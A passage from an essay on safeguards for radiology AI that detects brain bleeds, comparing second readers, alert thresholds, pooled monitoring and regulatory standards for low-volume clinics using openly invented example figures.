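| 5 | 45% | 25 years | 6 or 7 weeks |
| 10 | 26% | 50 years | 3 months |
| 30 | 10% | 150 years | 9 months |

Even these times are optimistic, because a hospital only learns about an uncaught bleed if somebody discovers it later. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random sample of the X-rays that an AI calls normal. That could work well at a large hospital, but an auditor who reread all 100 of the clinic's head scans each year would expect to find only one AI miss in five years, or one in fifty years if they reread a tenth of the scans.

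Many hospitals don't monitor their AI tools. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of American hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024.

### Pooled records and borrowed mistakes

If 100 such clinics combined their records, they would have 20 AI misses a year. After five years they could estimate their doctors' average catch rate to within about eight percentage points. But the average could hide differences between clinics. It would be 20% whether every clinic caught a fifth of the AI's misses or half of the clinics caught 40% and the rest caught none. The records should therefore include how many bleeds each doctor had read in the past year, so that researchers could test whether exposure affects the catch rate.

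Hospitals can pool results without sharing patients' scans. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system that analyses chest X-rays inside each hospital and shares only summary figures. It tracks how often an AI tool reports each finding and how often the people reading the X-rays accept its answer, so hospitals don't have to establish the correct diagnosis for every patient.

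In a trial with old X-rays at two NHS trusts, readers' agreement with the AI stayed level over three months at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers suspect the rise reflects growing automation bias, but each trust had only four readers, and agreement could also rise because people learn when a tool is right. The system kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers collected one trust's data too late to report on its images or the AI's output.

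Inserting test cases would give the clinic an answer sooner. The specialist centre has 40 AI misses a year, as many as the clinic would see in 200 years. If the centre shared those scans, the clinic could slip one a month into its doctor's work and test her on all 40 in less than three and a half years.

However, the result would probably overstate her skill. The centre knows about the 32 misses its specialists caught, but may never hear about the other eight, which were presumably harder to see. Twelve test bleeds a year would also greatly outnumber the clinic's two real ones, which could make her more willing than usual to report a bleed.

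### Safeguards for the clinic

The following table estimates what different safeguards would do for the clinic's patients. The assumptions are again invented.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Patients with a bleed who go undiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| AI and local doctor | Doctor catches 20% of the AI's misses | 8% |
| Remote second reader for every scan | Catches 80% of what the clinic missed | 1.6% |
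| The same, but with some reliance on the AI | Catches 40% of what the clinic missed | 4.8% |
| Remote second reader for AI alerts only | Never sees the AI's misses | 8% |
| Lower alert threshold | AI misses 5% of bleeds instead of 10% | 4% |
| Doctor reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer | Doctor catches 30% of the AI's misses | 7% |
| Automatic referral for certain symptoms | Rule covers 60% of patients, and the specialist catches 80% of what the clinic missed among them | 4.2% |
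| No AI | Doctor finds 60% of bleeds alone | 40% |

A remote second reader is the most effective single safeguard in the table if her errors are independent of the AI's and the local doctor's. She catches four-fifths of the remaining misses, so the share of patients who go undiagnosed falls from 8% to 1.6%. If she sees the AI's answer and half the time accepts it without properly checking, she catches only two-fifths of the misses, and 4.8% of patients go undiagnosed.

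The double-reading experiment gives some idea of how large this loss could be. Its second readers, who could see the first reader's marks, found 88% of the cancers overall but only 20 of the 52 (38%) that the first reader had missed. At that rate, 4.9% of the clinic's patients with a bleed would go undiagnosed. The missed cancers were presumably harder to see, so reliance on the first reader may not explain the whole gap. The clinic can at least hide the AI's result and the local doctor's opinion until the second reader has recorded her own. It also needs her answer before the patient goes home.

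Lowering the alert threshold needs no extra staff. Suppose the tool misses 10% of bleeds and raises false alarms on 5% of normal scans, which gives it a d′ (its ability to tell bleeds from normal scans) of about 2.9. At the same d′, halving the misses to 5% doubles the false alarms to 10%, or about five more a year at the clinic. Even these few could matter, because the generalist may not be able to tell which alerts are false. The trainees in the aneurysm study ordered more follow-up scans when the AI marked harmless vessels, and the clinic might likewise transfer more healthy patients.

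Asking the doctor to read each scan before seeing the AI's answer takes little effort, but it can't help her see a bleed she wouldn't recognise. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists who formed an opinion first followed wrong advice almost as often as those who didn't. A similar order did help at the German screening sites, where an alert appeared if a radiologist judged a mammogram normal and the AI strongly disagreed. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. However, the clinic also needs protection from the AI's misses, which such alerts don't provide.

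Automatically referring everyone with a sudden, severe headache to a specialist would take less of the specialist's time than double-checking every scan. But small bleeds may cause milder symptoms, so the rule could leave out many of the patients whose bleeds the AI also misses.

Not deploying the AI is the worst choice in this example, because the doctor would miss 40% of bleeds without it. Leaving an AI out makes more sense for types of case it handles badly. Glinkowski and colleagues recommend using fracture tools selectively for this reason. A clinic could use such a tool for wrists and send every suspected neck fracture to a specialist.

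For the clinic's 100 scans a year, I would choose a second reader who doesn't see the AI's answer, since that person would read only about two scans a week. Lowering the alert threshold as well would cut the share of undiagnosed patients to 0.8%.

### The case for uniform rules

A rule that applies to every site is easy to understand and inspect. It also avoids arguments about which hospitals count as specialist and what happens when a hospital's caseload changes.

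A rule based on a hospital's annual caseload would treat every shift there alike, even though the doctors' experience can vary. A brain-imaging specialist may cover a clinic for a weekend, and a trainee may be alone at a large centre at night. Karlsson and colleagues note that the staff on call at Swedish primary centres outside working hours may be less experienced than the daytime staff.

Exposure may also be a poor measure of skill. Among the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the one who had done the fewest examinations found polyps in the largest share of patients. If the clinic's doctors caught half of the AI's misses, their patients would be no worse off than the district hospital's, and extra rules for the clinic alone would be hard to justify.

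Equal standards matter for fairness as well, which is why FDA refused to exempt rural doctors from its minimum number of mammograms. But uniform procedures do not guarantee equal care. Requiring one doctor to check every scan leaves 2% of patients with a bleed undiagnosed at the centre and 8% at the clinic.

### The case for rules that vary by site

Requiring a second reader everywhere would reduce the risk at the clinic, but most of the readings would take place where they achieve least. Consider a region with one specialist centre, ten district hospitals and 50 clinics like those in the example:

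| Where every scan gets a second reading | Second readings a year | Extra bleeds found |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 35,000 | 20.8 |
| District hospitals and clinics | 15,000 | 14.4 |
| Clinics only | 5,000 | 6.4 |

Leaving out the specialist centre keeps 69% of the benefit with 43% of the work. The true advantage may be larger, because the bleeds that specialists miss are probably the hardest for a second reader to find.

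Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue for local safeguards on different grounds. They compare an AI tool to an antibiotic. Hospitals keep local records of which drugs work against which bacteria, and Awais and Rehman want similar records of how each AI tool performs on a hospital's own scanners and patients. A hospital might then change the tool's alert threshold if the manufacturer and regulators allow it. They say even departments without data specialists could assemble a local test set and track how often doctors overrule the tool.

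This is good advice for the specialist centre, but the clinic would need ten years to collect 20 scans with bleeds. Local testing is hardest at the sites whose doctors are least likely to notice that something is wrong. The clinic would have to borrow scans, preferably from hospitals with the same scanner.

### One standard, met in different ways

A regulator could instead set a single limit on harm and let hospitals choose how to meet it. Suppose no more than 3% of patients with a bleed may go undiagnosed. The specialist centre already meets this limit at 2%. The district hospital could meet it with the lower alert threshold, which would cut its rate from 5% to 2.5%. The same threshold would leave the clinic at 4%, so it would need a second reader.

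This seems the best of the three approaches, because it gives patients similar protection without demanding work that does little good. A doctor who moves could also prove her skill by taking a test on scans the AI had missed and carrying the result with her. If she did well enough, her clinic might not need a second reader for every scan. The test would have to include easy and hard misses in realistic proportions, or it would overstate her skill.

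One objection is that the limit gives the specialist centre no reason to improve, even though it misses more bleeds than any other site in the region. The regulator could require every hospital to investigate each missed bleed it later discovers, so that most investigations would take place where most of the harm occurs.

A more serious objection is that a clinic with two bleeds a year can never show that it meets a 3% limit. The regulator would have to approve arrangements instead of judging each clinic's results. For example, it could accept any clinic that used an independent second reader and reported its misses, then check how well the arrangement worked across all of them. Over five years, 100 clinics would see about 1,000 bleeds. They would overlook about 16 if the second readers worked independently and about 48 if those readers accepted the AI's answer half the time. The regulator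 could detect that difference in the pooled records if the clinics traced what later happened to their patients, but no single clinic could detect it from its own ten bleeds.
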